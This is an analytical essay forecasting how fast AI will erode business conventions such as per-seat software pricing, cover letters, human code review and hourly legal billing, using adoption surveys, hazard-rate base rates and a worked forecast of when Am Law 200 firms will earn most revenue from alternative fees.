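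He and colleagues also doubt that AI caused the whole doubling. When they compared developers with colleagues in the same month, AI accounted for an increase by a factor of about 1.5. The rest of the increase appeared among all developers at once in early 2026 and may have come from better models, the review tools or something unrelated to AI. The gain was 44% in code begun since 2022 and only about 12% in older code, where the estimate was too imprecise to rule out no gain. The company gave its engineers unlimited AI budgets, so they treat its results as an upper bound for the industry.

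Open-source projects have kept to the convention more closely. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers the public code of 224 organizations that work on AI. Human reviewers still looked at about 80% of the pull requests that showed no sign of AI, the same share as in early 2024. The rate was typically 8 points lower for pull requests with visible AI use, but this gap disappeared after correcting for who was contributing. Among "fleet operators", contributors who run many agents, the rate fell below 30%, but it was already only about 50% in early 2024, before the agents. The convention looks weaker in other projects. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests written by a person together with AI closed without any explicit review.

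If human review can't keep up, finished software should increase less than code does. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) measured this for more than 100,000 developers on the code-hosting site GitHub. They matched each developer who took up an AI tool with a similarly active one from a year earlier. With tools of every generation, from autocomplete to autonomous agents, developers saved 180% more changes to their code. They worked on 50% more projects but published only 30% more releases, the packaged versions that users install.

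Demirer and colleagues explain the gap with a production model in which each stage combines the output of the stage before it with human effort. Their estimates imply that these two inputs are poor substitutes, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.25. In a simplified version with equal weights,

output = (½ × code^(−3) + ½ × human effort^(−3))^(−1/3)

where each input starts at 1. If the amount of code doubles and human effort stays the same, output rises by 21%. If the amount of code becomes infinite, output rises by 26%. Nearly all of the possible gain comes from the first doubling, and after that only more human effort, or less need for it, can raise output much.

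The gap could have causes other than review. Developers may put more changes into each release, in which case the number of releases would understate the gain. Testing, packaging and deciding what to build also take human effort. Demand could also be a limit, since Demirer and colleagues found more new apps in several app stores but no increase in the use of new apps.

It is hardest to say when human code review lost its rationale, because it may still have one. The earliest sensible date is mid-2025, by which time writing code at the company took so little effort that people could no longer review all of it carefully. But AI review may catch many mistakes without teaching a colleague how the program works, and He and colleagues note that researchers have only begun to evaluate it.

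At the company, the share of pull requests with a human review has fallen 21 points. If most of that fall came in the ten months after the mandate, and the share has kept falling at the same pace, it would drop below half in about January 2027. Under a stricter measure, which counts only reviews where a person reads the change closely enough to comment on it, the share was already below half before the mandate.

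Interdependence is the main reason human review persists. To give it up, the company had to introduce AI reviewers, then decide which changes a program could approve alone. It would also need another way for its engineers to learn what is in the code. Individual developers seem to be moving in the same direction. In the survey for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 39 to 46% of respondents had used AI to write review comments that they then checked, and only 13 to 23% had let it write comments autonomously.

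### Adding young cases to the base rate

If we count from the end of 2024 for seats, April 2023 for cover letters and mid-2025 for code review, these conventions have spent a combined total of about seven years at risk. Suppose seat pricing ends when seats bring in less than half of spending, cover letters end when employers stop asking for them, and human code review ends when people review fewer than half of changes. As far as anyone can tell, none of the three has ended.

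The early cases show no endings in seven years at risk, which is what a forecaster should expect if AI makes no difference. At the 2.6% yearly hazard from the table of past cases, the chance of this is 83%. If AI had made conventions much more fragile, raising the hazard to 20%, the chance would be 21%. The evidence therefore favors the old rate over the fast one by about four to one. A forecaster who began by thinking the fast rate twice as likely should now think the old one twice as likely, but should still be far from certain.

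The result also depends heavily on the end point chosen for the cover letter convention. If the convention ended when employers stopped paying for tailored proposals, the group has one ending in a total of about six years at risk. That gives a hazard of 17% a year and a median life of about four years, with a rough 95% interval from six months to thirty years.

These conventions are not typical either. Researchers chose software and online freelancing because the work leaves detailed logs and AI arrived there early. Demirer and colleagues call software by far the most advanced application of generative AI and warn that their estimates may not apply to other fields. Conventions that ended quickly are probably missing, as in the table of past cases.

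The cases are more useful as evidence of how a convention weakens. Vendors still sell software by the seat but now also charge for usage. Applicants still send cover letters, but employers give them little weight. Programmers still approve code changes, often without comment. Checking only whether the old form survives would miss most of what happened, so a forecast needs separate measures of the form's survival and of what people get from it.

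The count of endings will become more informative fairly soon. Together, the three conventions add three years at risk every year, so if all of them are still in use, they will reach 15 years at risk in the second half of 2029. By the rule of three, no endings in that time would put the yearly hazard below 20% with about 95% confidence.

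## Whether AI shortens the lag

The conventions in the past cases persisted for a median of 15 years, or 27 if QWERTY is included. The three early AI cases are too recent to show whether conventions that AI undercuts will end sooner, so a forecaster has to rely on argument to adjust the historical rate. The rapid spread of AI, the usual reason given for expecting quick change, shortens a lag only if it weakens whatever holds the convention in place.

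### How many people and firms use AI

Americans have taken up AI quickly. The St. Louis Fed's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026) reports on a survey by Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming of adults aged 18 to 64. In August 2024, 45% of respondents used generative AI, and 33% of those with jobs used it at work. By May 2026, those shares had risen to 62% and 45%.

Firms are further behind. Every two weeks the US Census Bureau asks about 200,000 businesses whether they used AI in the previous two weeks. *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a running table of the results from the consultancy Kent Applied, shows the share that had rising from 17.3% in mid-November 2025 to 25.0% at the start of November 2026. If that pace continued along a logistic curve, half of firms would be using AI by early 2029.

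Older figures are hard to compare with these because the Bureau changed its question. Until November 2025 it asked only about AI used in producing goods or services. Tabarrok (2026) reports in *AI and Employment* that use by that measure rose from 3.7% in September 2023 to about 10% in late 2025, and that the broader wording then gave about 18%. In October 2026 the Bureau replaced "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" to comply with an executive order (Willison, 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*). The share went from 24.6% to 24.2%, so the new name probably made little difference.

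Surveys that report much higher use often sample or weight firms differently. John Haltiwanger, an economist who helped design the Census Bureau's AI questions, explained in the Richmond Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption* (2026) that an Atlanta Fed survey reached nearly 80% by giving more weight to firms with more employees. About 90% of American firms have fewer than 20 employees, but they account for only about a fifth of jobs. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reports that more than half of businesses paid for AI in September, but its data appear to come from customers of Ramp, a corporate card company. In the Census data, about 41% of firms with 250 or more employees used AI by early October. For a pricing convention, the figure for large firms is usually more relevant, since they do most of the spending.

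Firms have predicted their own use of AI quite well over short periods. According to a Federal Reserve note (2026), around 9% of firms at the start of 2025 planned to use AI within six months, and about that many did by the end of June. Last winter the expected share for six months later was 22%, and surveys from May to July found actual use between 20.6% and 21.8%.

### Using AI without reorganizing work

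These surveys count a business that uses AI to polish emails the same as one that has rebuilt its billing around AI. The St. Louis Fed column describes adoption as "widespread but shallow". In more than 80% of occupations, at least one worker in five uses AI, but fewer than 3% of tasks are done with AI by more than half of the people who do them. A manager who wanted to redesign a task around AI would usually find that most of the staff still did it without AI.

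The Census Bureau asked more detailed questions between November 2025 and February 2026. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) found that 57% of the firms using AI used it in three or fewer business functions, most often sales and marketing. Two-thirds used it only to help people with tasks they already did. Of the firms that had replaced any tasks with AI, 71% had replaced only a small number. About 117,000 businesses answered, around 10% of those asked, and they may not be typical.

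Other surveys have found similar results. In *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, and nine in ten reported no effect from AI on employment or productivity at their firms over the previous three years. The executives themselves used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week. Among small and midsized British firms that use AI, 86% said job roles had not changed, according to IT Brief UK.

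Much of this evidence is nearly a year old, and use has deepened since. *How Organizations Use AI* (Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) measured the text that OpenAI's models produced for organizations with ChatGPT Enterprise accounts. This output grew sevenfold between June 2025 and March 2026. It grew about fourfold among organizations that already had accounts in June 2025, so about half of the growth came from existing customers. All the researchers worked for OpenAI or were its paid contractors. A company can also generate four times as much text without reorganizing, and the paper concludes that firms are still learning how to fit AI into their work.

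### Reasons to expect a shorter lag

Users need little new equipment to adopt AI. *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, McCrory and colleagues, 2025) attributes AI's rapid adoption partly to its running on computers and networks that people already have and responding to ordinary typing or speech. An office can start using AI for its invoices the same afternoon, whereas factories that wanted a motor for each machine had to wait for suitable machine tools, cheap power and often a new building.

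AI also improves much faster than earlier technologies did. Tractors spread in two stages, according to the Washington Examiner's *The AI revolution is running ahead of the workplace*, which draws on research by the economist Daniel Gross. The first machines suited only a few jobs on wheat farms, and tractors became common in the Corn Belt only after manufacturers built cheap, versatile models such as the Farmall. The *Examiner* compares today's AI with the early tractor, but the second stage could come much sooner for AI. Chatterji and colleagues found that use accelerated in early 2026 among all their customers at once, both new and long-standing. Something that affected them all must have changed, and better models are a likely cause.

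AI may also do some of the work of adapting an organization to AI, which could shorten the lag the most. Appel and colleagues credit the economist Anton Korinek with the point that AI could take over from skilled workers the job of working out how to use a new technology. *From the firm- to the application-level* (Castellacci 2026) gives an example from KPMG, an accounting and consulting firm that helps clients move between versions of business software. In 2025 KPMG connected an AI assistant to 200,000 pages of its records of past moves. Coding errors fell by half and consultants reported saving about 90 minutes a day. KPMG has an interest in reporting good results, but this migration work is the type of work that made dial telephones slow to arrive.

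### Reasons to expect an ordinary one

Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* that people, organizations and institutions limit how fast AI can spread, however quickly the models improve. They expect change to be slowest where mistakes have serious consequences. The main reply, which *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* also describes, is that capable AI systems could do the work of adaptation themselves.

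Liability and privacy rules seem to hold back AI use. Medical secretaries do a lot of paperwork, and a common measure of AI capability predicts that 61% of them would use AI, but the St. Louis Fed found that 16.8% do. It found similar gaps for tasks such as prescribing treatment and checking documents for compliance, where errors are expensive. Better models may make fewer errors without changing who is liable for them.

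Organizations also depend on knowledge that nobody has written down. Castellacci notes that adapting a general technology costs more when the user's processes are unusual, so the same technology can spread quickly in some settings and slowly in others. KPMG's assistant worked because KPMG had kept a good archive, and someone had to choose the useful pages from about three million documents. Appel and colleagues expect some firms to need costly work on their data before AI can handle complex tasks. A firm whose billing rules exist mainly in one clerk's head has few written rules to give the software.

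Individual gains from AI often don't change the organization. *AI and jobs* (del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, 2025) reviewed studies in which AI raised workers' output by 20 to 60% in controlled trials and 15 to 30% in the field. Open-source programmers reorganized their time around the tools, but companies often changed very little. Adapting can also cost money at first. McElheran et al. (2025) found that, from 2017 to 2021, American manufacturers that adopted AI did worse in the short run and then grew.

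AI researchers seem to expect a long delay between capability and use. In a 2023 survey, their median forecast was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labor. Progress since the survey makes both dates look late. Changing the wording of such questions moves the answers by 10 to 15 years, which is unlikely to explain the whole 69-year gap.

### What AI can and cannot weaken

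AI has the best chance of shortening the lag when interdependence holds a convention in place, because AI can speed up rewriting forms, converting records, updating software and retraining staff. For AT&T's switch to dial telephones, about 5 of the 15 points in the interdependence score were for information: numbers, directories, billing tickets, the timing of calls and cost accounts. AI could have helped with these, but not much with the wiring, buildings and handsets. In a modern office, a much larger share of the points would be for software and documents.

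When firms keep a convention because each expects the others to keep it, the first firm to switch loses business even if switching is free. In the earlier example, with hourly deals worth 4, job-priced deals worth 6 and a switching cost of 2, free switching would lower the tipping point only from 60% to 40%.

AI could also translate between the two methods, which could shorten or lengthen the lag. Suppose a firm that prices by the job can use AI to restate its quotes in hours, so that a deal with an hourly firm is worth 2 to it instead of nothing. The first firms to switch then lose less, and the tipping point falls from 60% to 50%. But if hourly firms can translate job prices as well, they lose less by staying, and the tipping point rises to 67%. Clients who convert a law firm's fixed fee back into hours already do this by hand. A forecaster should therefore ask who benefits from the translation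 before counting it as a reason for a shorter lag.

AI does least to shorten the lag when contracts, incomes or rules protect a convention. It can draft a new agreement in minutes, but it does not bring the renewal date forward or remove anyone's veto. If a contract lasts three years and three parties must all agree to change it at renewal, each with an 80% chance of approving, the average wait is 4.4 years. AI may even strengthen opposition if it threatens the income of people who hold a veto. It can shorten the lag indirectly by making the old arrangement so expensive that the parties reopen it early, as Coca-Cola and its bottlers did when sugar prices soared.

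### Firms that never had the convention

New firms have nothing to convert and aren't bound by the agreements established firms signed, so their growth alone can bring a convention below half of all use.

New firms that build their work around AI are organized differently. *AI-Native Firms* (Kim and Koning, 2026) found that such startups were 25% smaller than others of the same age and industry, with about 15% lower shares of managers and of entry-level workers. Investors valued the two groups about the same. All were venture-backed or had come through the startup program Y Combinator, so they are not typical new businesses. The paper measured staffing, which is weak evidence of how the firms charge.

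Haltiwanger says business applications surged again in 2025 and 2026, past their pandemic peak, and that AI is an important reason. The increase is especially large among businesses that will probably have no employees. These businesses may take a long time to win much of an industry's spending.

The share that new firms win each year sets a rough ceiling on the lag:

share still using the old convention after t years = (1 − g)^t

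Here g is the share of the remaining business that moves each year to firms without the convention. If g is 3%, the convention falls below half of the business in about 23 years, even if no established firm drops it. At 7% this takes just under ten years, and at 10% less than seven. The formula assumes that new firms do without the convention, but a new firm that sells to large established customers may have to accept their purchasing rules. In a trade that requires a license, g may be close to zero.

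### Replacements that do not settle

Rapid improvement in AI can also delay the end of a convention, because the replacement may itself become obsolete. Suppose switching from hourly to job pricing costs a firm 10 once, in the same units as before. Spread over five years, that is 2 a year, which gives the tipping point of 60%. If the firm expects AI to make job pricing obsolete after two years, the cost is 5 a year and the tipping point rises to 90%. If AI also halves the cost of switching, the annual cost is 2.5 and the tipping point is 65%, so the lower switching cost roughly offsets the shorter useful life.

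It is sometimes sensible for a firm to wait before replacing an old convention. Salesforce has repeatedly changed how it charges for AI agents, and a customer that rebuilt its budgeting each time would have had to redo the work. Hybrids of old and new conventions are attractive for the same reason, since a firm can change the new part and leave the old part alone.

Improvement also increases the gain from switching. If job pricing became worth 12 instead of 6, the tipping point would be 56% even with a two-year life. The effect on the lag depends on whether the gain grows faster than the useful life of each replacement shrinks, and nobody has measured either for a pricing convention.

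Forecasters should ask separately when an old convention will end and what will replace it. Hourly billing, for example, could fall below half of spending while the rest is split among several methods, none of which lasts. The first question would then have an answer, but the second might not.

### A rule for adjusting the base rate

Only part of a lag is work, such as rewriting systems and training people. The rest is waiting for contracts to expire, for others to move or for someone to agree. AI should shorten the work and leave the waiting alone unless there is a specific reason to think otherwise:

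adjusted lag = base lag × (1 − w + w/s)

Here w is the share of the lag spent on work AI can do, and s is how many times faster that work goes with AI. If w is 60%, then 40% of the lag would remain even if AI made that work instant.

The field studies of AI and KPMG's 90 minutes a day both put s at about 1.2 to 1.3. But tools are improving, and a forecast may cover ten years or more. The developers on GitHub who took up AI tools saved nearly three times as many changes to their code, though they published only 30% more releases. An s of 3 is a reasonable middle value for a long forecast, and a forecaster should also try 1.25 and 10. With s at 3 and a base lag of 15 years, the adjustments are roughly:

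| What mainly holds the convention | w | Multiply the lag by | New lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interdependence, mostly software and documents | 60% | 0.60 | 9 years |
| Interdependence, with buildings and equipment | 30% | 0.80 | 12 years |
| Mutual expectation | 20% | 0.87 | 13 years |
| Contracts, incomes and rules | 10% | 0.93 | 14 years |

The values of w are judgments, though AT&T's score gives rough support to the 30%. A forecaster who knows the convention well should replace them, for example by listing what has to happen before the convention ends, estimating how long each step would take without AI, and adding up the times for the steps AI could do. If new firms can enter easily, the forecaster should also calculate the ceiling from entry and use it if it is shorter.

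Weighted scenarios are the best way to state the uncertainty. The table below uses them for one convention, shown in its first row. In the ordinary scenario, AI makes no difference. In the second, AI speeds up the work as the rule predicts. In the third, the yearly hazard is 20%, because new firms take over the market or a shock makes everyone change. The last row weights these scenarios at 30%, 50% and 20%.

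| Scenario | Median lag | Ended within 5 years | Ended within 10 years | Still in use after 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary lag | 15 years | 21% | 37% | 25% |
| Faster reorganization | 9 years | 32% | 54% | 10% |
| Rapid turnover | 3 years | 67% | 89% | under 1% |
| Weighted forecast | 8 years | 36% | 56% | 12% |

The weighted row averages the probabilities. Averaging the three medians instead would give almost ten years, which is too long, and would hide the chance of a very early or very late end. The forecast gives a one-in-ten chance that the convention ends within about a year and a one-in-ten chance that it lasts more than 34 years.

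The forecast depends more on the scenario weights than on any other number, and the weights are also judgments. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* recommends that planners decide in advance what evidence would make them reassess. For conventions, one trigger could be a fall, from 66% to below half, in the share of AI-using firms in the Census survey that use AI only to help with existing tasks. The forecaster should then move weight from the ordinary scenario to faster reorganization. If firms without the convention began taking more than a tenth of an industry's remaining business each year, rapid turnover would deserve a weight much higher than 20%.

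## A worked forecast: hourly legal fees

### From fee schedules to timesheets

In 1971 a couple buying a house in Fairfax County, Virginia, needed a lawyer to check the title. The first one they asked quoted 1% of the property's value, the figure on the county bar association's list of minimum fees. They wrote to 36 others, and none of the 19 who replied offered to charge less. The Virginia State Bar had never formally disciplined anyone for charging less than such a list, but its ethics committee had said that lawyers who did so habitually would be presumed to have committed misconduct. The U.S. Supreme Court, in *Goldfarb v. Virginia State Bar* (1975), ruled that the arrangement was price fixing.

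Hourly billing was already the dominant method by then, and the ruling removed a competing one. The Court could end the fee schedules because they depended on bar associations, which it could order to stop. No single body can end hourly billing, because it depends on a very large number of separate agreements between firms and clients.

LawFuel's *From 40 Hours To 4* reports that commentators, including LawFuel, have predicted the end of hourly billing every year since 1995. According to Helms (2026), in *AI's Impact on Law Firms*, people expected electronic document search, offshore labor, and new kinds of legal service company to end it. The 2008 financial crisis seemed more likely to do so. Clients began to go through bills line by line, and yearly rate increases fell from 5 or 6% to around 2% for most of a decade, but clients kept paying by the hour.

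This record is a reason to give less weight to surveys of expectations. The Swiss Arbitration Association's *The price of anticipated efficiency* quotes a 2026 survey in which 62% of legal departments thought AI would significantly reduce hourly billing. The record is weaker evidence about how long hourly billing will last once it is obsolete, because hours were still a fair measure of most legal work until a few years ago.

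### What hourly billing is still good for

The billable hour serves more functions than critics usually acknowledge. One commentator quoted in TaxProf Blog's *Will AI End the Billable Hour* (2025) thinks it persists because it solves problems that other pricing models can't, but that claim is too strong.

Hourly billing puts the risk of unpredictable work on the client. Suppose a lawsuit will take 200 hours if the other side settles and 600 if it fights, with equal odds, and the firm charges $600 an hour. A fixed fee based on the average would be $240,000. If the other side fights, the firm would do 200 hours, or $120,000, of unpaid work. AI that halved the time for every task would only halve that loss. Even Duane Morris, a law firm arguing for other arrangements, accepts that hourly fees can be fair for intense one-off matters. It objects to them for recurring advice, because clients start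 to ration their calls when each one costs money.

Clients also use hours to check what they are paying for. In The Geek in Review's *CounselLink's Kris Satkunas on Rising Legal Spend* (2026), Kris Satkunas says many clients who agree to a flat fee still ask for a "shadow bill" showing the hours behind it. Satkunas analyzes invoices for CounselLink, a LexisNexis product that companies use to manage legal bills. Some companies let firms enter a flat fee as if it were hourly, so their records appear to show a lawyer charging $20,000 an hour.

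Many law firms give lawyers an annual target for billed hours and tie bonuses to it, so a change in how clients pay also disrupts how firms pay their lawyers.

AI removes the link between hours and the amount of work done, at least in research, drafting and document review. Firms have been slow to feel this, partly because they weren't collecting for all those hours. Thomson Reuters found that firms collect about 86% of the value of junior lawyers' work. If AI eliminates the 14 hours in every hundred that the firm would have written off, its income doesn't fall.

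Hourly billing meets the checklist for obsolescence for predictable work that software can mostly do, but probably not for a hard-fought lawsuit. A reasonable starting date for its obsolescence is 2024, though 2023 or 2025 would be easy to defend. The choice changes the persistence time by about a year but doesn't affect the forecast date, because both methods below work forward from today.

### Where hourly billing stands

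Thomson Reuters' figure of 90% of legal spending billed hourly comes from clients' records. Firms report a somewhat lower share. *The American Lawyer*, a trade magazine, asks the 200 largest US firms, known as the Am Law 200, how much of their revenue comes from alternative fee arrangements, meaning anything other than ordinary hourly billing. *These Am Law Firms Lead the Way on AFAs* (Maloney, 2026) reports that the average rose from 14.6% in fiscal 2018 to 16.4% in fiscal 2025, while the median rose from 14% to 14.7%. The sources may differ partly because some clients' records show flat fees as hourly ones.

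The use of alternative fees varies widely by firm and type of work. DLA Piper gets 40.9% of its revenue from them, and Chapman and Cutler, which handles many similar transactions, gets 55%. At Kirkland & Ellis, the largest firm in the world by revenue, they rose from a "modest" amount to about 30% of litigation revenue in five years, so lawsuits can be billed this way too. LexisNexis' *CounselLink 2026 Trends Report* (2026) found alternative fees on 27% of employment matters and 22% of intellectual property matters, compared with an average of 8.3%.

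A firm can offer alternatives to hourly fees and still bill mostly by the hour. *Law Firms Embrace AFAs, But Clients Want More Flexibility* (Brown, 2025) reports that alternative fee arrangements are widespread but that firms give clients a limited choice of them. In a survey reported by ABA Journal's *Firms may have to embrace changes in billing methods to succeed*, 47% of large firms had received more requests for these arrangements, so demand may be growing. But in another survey that Maloney cites, only 11 of 75 firms had meaningfully changed their pricing because of AI.

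Hourly billing has also been very profitable. In 2025 the rates that clients agreed to pay large firms rose by 7.3%, and hours worked rose by 1.9%, according to Thomson Reuters. Its *Law Firm Rates Report 2026* (2025) shows that hours rose only 6% over nearly 20 years, while rates rose 122%. Firms can therefore make up for a slow loss of hours by raising rates, but a fast loss would be harder to offset. If AI halved a firm's hours and no new work replaced them, rate increases of 7.3% a year would take almost ten years to restore its income.

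So far AI seems to have raised billed hours at some firms. Clio's *2026 Legal Trends Report* (2026), which uses data from Clio's practice-management software, found that the average lawyer recorded 28% of an eight-hour day as billable in 2016 and 39% in 2025. Clio projects 42% for 2026, about a quarter of an hour a day more than in 2025. Firms using Clio's AI also record 8.1% more revenue per lawyer than comparable firms that don't. Clio has an interest in this result because it sells the AI, and the revenue gap may arise because firms that were already growing are more likely to buy it. The result is still plausible, because lawyers who spend less time on unbilled chores have more time to bill. A small firm with a waiting list can fill the hours AI saves with new work, while lawyers for a large company would lose those hours.

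Corporate clients may be moving the other way. The same month, according to The Professions Cloud's *Clients Are Doing the AI Math* (2026), a report from the legal software company Everlaw described in-house lawyers using AI to cut their use of outside firms. Artificial Lawyer's *Some Clients See Law Firm Spend Drop Just as AI Embeds* reports an earlier survey in which 26% of in-house teams expected to spend less on law firms in 2026. Satkunas is skeptical of such expectations because invoices show rates rising and demand holding up.

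If companies take work in-house, they will start with routine matters, which are the easiest to price at a flat fee. That would leave law firms with a larger proportion of unpredictable work, which could raise the hourly share of their revenue.

In Britain and Ireland, fixed fees already cover 53% of matters and hourly billing 32%, according to Legal Futures' *Inside the UK & Ireland Legal Insights Report 2026*, which draws on Clio's data. These shares count a will the same as a merger, so hourly billing's share of revenue is probably much higher. Still, they show that a legal market can work with only a minority of everyday jobs billed by the hour.

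### The rules on charging for work done with AI

Under the American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512, from July 2024, lawyers who bill by the hour may charge only for the time they actually spend, including time spent checking AI output. The opinion also warns that charging the same flat fee as before may be unreasonable if AI has made the work much quicker. *The billable hour is not dead, but AI is chipping away* (Stashenko, 2026) reports that about 70% of firms had adopted AI tools by August 2026, so this guidance now applies to most of the profession.

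The warning about flat fees weakens one motive for switching to them, because a firm that switches to keep the savings from AI may have to give some back. Accountants are having a similar argument with the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), whose June 2026 guidelines for tax practitioners said that bills should reflect the time AI saves on research and drafting. WICPA's *AICPA seeks IRS clarity on AI guidelines, CPA fees* (2026) reports the accountants' objection that the wording seems to leave no room for pricing by value. A rule that treats time as the proper basis for a fee can preserve the hour as a standard even where nobody bills by it.

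### Baker McKenzie changes its default

In November 2026 Baker McKenzie, eighth on *The American Lawyer*'s list, announced that it had begun to charge clients by value and would stop using hourly fees as its default. Its chair, Sunny Mann, told the *Wall Street Journal* that the hourly rate "isn't the right metric" and predicted that others would follow, according to Speck's *WSJ: Baker McKenzie Looks to Abandon the Billable Hour as Default* (2026). Mann expects AI to speed up deals and so increase their number, and thinks cheaper litigation might lead to more of it. The head of the firm's Australian practice made the same promise about hourly billing in Doraisamy's *Bakers’ Aussie head on why hourly billing ‘will no longer be the default’* (2026). In LawFuel's *Baker McKenzie AI Chief Predicts BigLaw Shakeout* (2026), the firm's innovation chief forecasts large changes to pricing across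 the industry.

This is a major defection in the sense used earlier, and it matters because a client who does nothing will no longer get an hourly bill. Clients who prefer hourly billing can presumably still ask for it, though. Maloney quotes a consultant who has seen clients express interest in an alternative and then settle on a familiar hourly price.

LawFuel argues that when a firm uses a fixed fee to win a place on a client's list of approved firms, its rivals feel pressure to match the fee. But *AI Adoption Pushes Law Firms Toward Alternative Fees* reports that most large firms expect gradual change, at a pace set by competition and clients' bargaining power.

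### A question that a survey can settle

*The American Lawyer*'s survey gives a usable end point:

> In which fiscal year will Am Law 200 firms first report earning, on average, more than half of their revenue from alternative fee arrangements?

The magazine reported the fiscal 2025 figures in August 2026, so the answer for any year is available the following summer. A question about the 100 largest firms would track spending more closely, but the ongoing series covers 200. If the survey stops, the question should instead resolve in the first year that ordinary hourly billing accounts for less than half of legal spending in Thomson Reuters' data.

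Chapman and Cutler counts fee caps as alternative arrangements in its survey, but a capped fee is still hourly until the bill reaches the cap, so the survey will overstate how far firms have moved from hourly billing. It is still the best public series, and a forecaster can accept a known bias if the question names the survey as its source.

### An estimate from past cases

Excluding QWERTY, the past cases had five endings in 106 years at risk, which gives a yearly hazard of 4.7% and a median remaining life of 14.7 years. At that rate, counting from the end of 2026, hourly billing has a 10% chance of losing its majority by 2029, 50% by 2041 and 90% by 2075.

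The adjustment for AI depends on what holds the convention in place. Hourly billing survives partly because firms and clients are each waiting for the other to move, and partly because lawyers' incomes depend on it. Under the earlier rule's assumptions, AI could do 20% of the work of ending a convention of the first type and 10% for the second, so this forecast uses 15% for a mix of the two. If AI triples the speed of that part, the lag shrinks by a tenth, to 13.2 years, and the dates become 2029, 2040 and 2070.

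The early date is not believable because it would require the alternative share to rise from about 16% to more than half in two or three years. The hazard method misses this because it treats a convention as either in force or ended.

### An estimate from yearly renewals

The threshold estimate tracks the hourly share of revenue year by year. Large firms raise their rates annually, so it is reasonable to assume firms and clients renegotiate terms about once a year. The switching rate is the fraction of remaining hourly revenue that moves to another kind of fee at each renegotiation.

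The hourly share fell from 85.4% in fiscal 2018 to 83.6% in fiscal 2025, a switching rate of 0.3% a year. At that pace, hourly billing would keep its majority into the next century.

AI should raise the switching rate, and 3% a year is a defensible guess. Maloney's survey found that about one firm in seven had already changed its pricing because of AI. If the same proportion changes its pricing each year, and each firm moves a fifth of its hourly work, about 3% of hourly revenue switches annually. Kirkland's litigation practice has probably moved faster. If non-hourly fees had a modest beginning there of 10% of revenue, the hourly share has shrunk by 5% a year. Because client and firm both have to agree, a 3% switching rate means that each is willing to switch about 17% of the time each year.

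Once enough others have switched, the rest should follow quickly. The threshold formula gave a tipping point of 37.5% if the new method is worth three times as much as the old. Clients who convert a flat fee back into hours make it easier to switch early, so 35% is a fair assumption. After that point, suppose 15% of hourly revenue switches each year.

If fiscal 2026 looks like fiscal 2025, the hourly share falls to 64% in 2035, past the tipping point, then to 54% in 2036 and 46% in 2037. The range is based on a one-in-ten chance that the switching rate before the tipping point is 10% or more, which would mean the whole industry switching at twice Kirkland's pace, and a one-in-ten chance that it is 0.5% or less. A 10% rate gives 2031, and a 0.5% rate gives 2079.

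This estimate needs no further adjustment for AI, because moving from 0.3% to 3% already assumes a large effect.

Hourly fees could also fall below half of revenue without anyone switching to alternative fees, if AI cut the hours and firms couldn't raise rates to compensate. But if revenue from alternative fees stayed the same, halving hourly revenue would still leave it at 72% of the total, and it would have to fall by 80% to reach half.

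### The forecast

| Estimate | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past cases, adjusted for AI | 2029 | 2040 | 2070 |
| Yearly renewals | 2031 | 2037 | 2079 |
| Forecast | 2031 | 2038 | 2075 |

The forecast takes its early date from the renewal estimate, for the reason given above, and sets the other two dates roughly midway between the two estimates. If persistence is counted from 2024, the median is 14 years. The late date is not meant too literally, since few people would be confident that a list of the 200 largest law firms will still exist in 2075. It reflects a real chance that hourly billing will outlast any period a law firm or client can plan for.

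The next table lists every assumption and shows how the estimate's median date shifts when that assumption alone changes. The first three assumptions belong to the estimate from past cases, which has a median of 2040, and the rest belong to the renewal estimate, which has a median of 2037.

| Assumption | Value used | Basis | Alternatives | Median date becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median lag of past cases | 14.7 years | Nine cases, without QWERTY | 27 years, with QWERTY | 2051 |
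| Share of the lag that AI can work on | 15% | Judgment | 5% or 40% | 2041 or 2037 |
| Speed of that work with AI | 3 times | Judgment | 1.25 or 10 times | 2041 or 2039 |
| Alternative share in fiscal 2026 | 16.4% | Survey for fiscal 2025 | 10%, from clients' records | 2039 |
| Switching rate before the tipping point | 3% a year | Judgment | 0.5% or 10% | 2079 or 2031 |
| Tipping point | 35% | Threshold formula, invented payoffs | 25% or 60% | 2033 or 2043 |
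| Switching rate after the tipping point | 15% a year | Judgment | 5% or 30% | 2040 or 2036 |

The switching rate before the tipping point affects the forecast far more than any other assumption, and varying it moves the result by up to 48 years. It also has the least evidence behind it, because nobody has yet observed a full year of pricing since a firm the size of Baker McKenzie changed its default. A tipping point above 50% would not change the forecast, because hourly billing would lose its majority first.

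The model also assumes that all hourly work can eventually switch. If a third of it is so unpredictable that neither lawyer nor client would ever want a fixed fee, 2038 is too early unless the other two-thirds switches at a higher rate.

### A model of how firms value their own staff

*What Capital After Labor?* (Shin, 2026) models a related change inside companies, from judging staff by their time to judging them by their output. In the model, as a firm uses more AI, the return on managing by time falls and the return on managing by output rises. Past a threshold level of AI use, managing by output has the higher return, and a firm that still counts hours loses productivity.

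Shin's evidence comes from 365 listed Korean companies, whose selling, general and administrative costs rose from 18.3% of revenue in 2018 to 20.1% in 2024. Shin reads this as an early sign of strain in firms that still manage by time. The timing makes that doubtful, because the ratio had already reached 20.1% in 2020, before generative AI was widely used, and was back at 18.3% in 2022. These costs also include items unrelated to timesheets, such as advertising. The paper doesn't estimate where the threshold lies, so it can't be used to date the change for any company.

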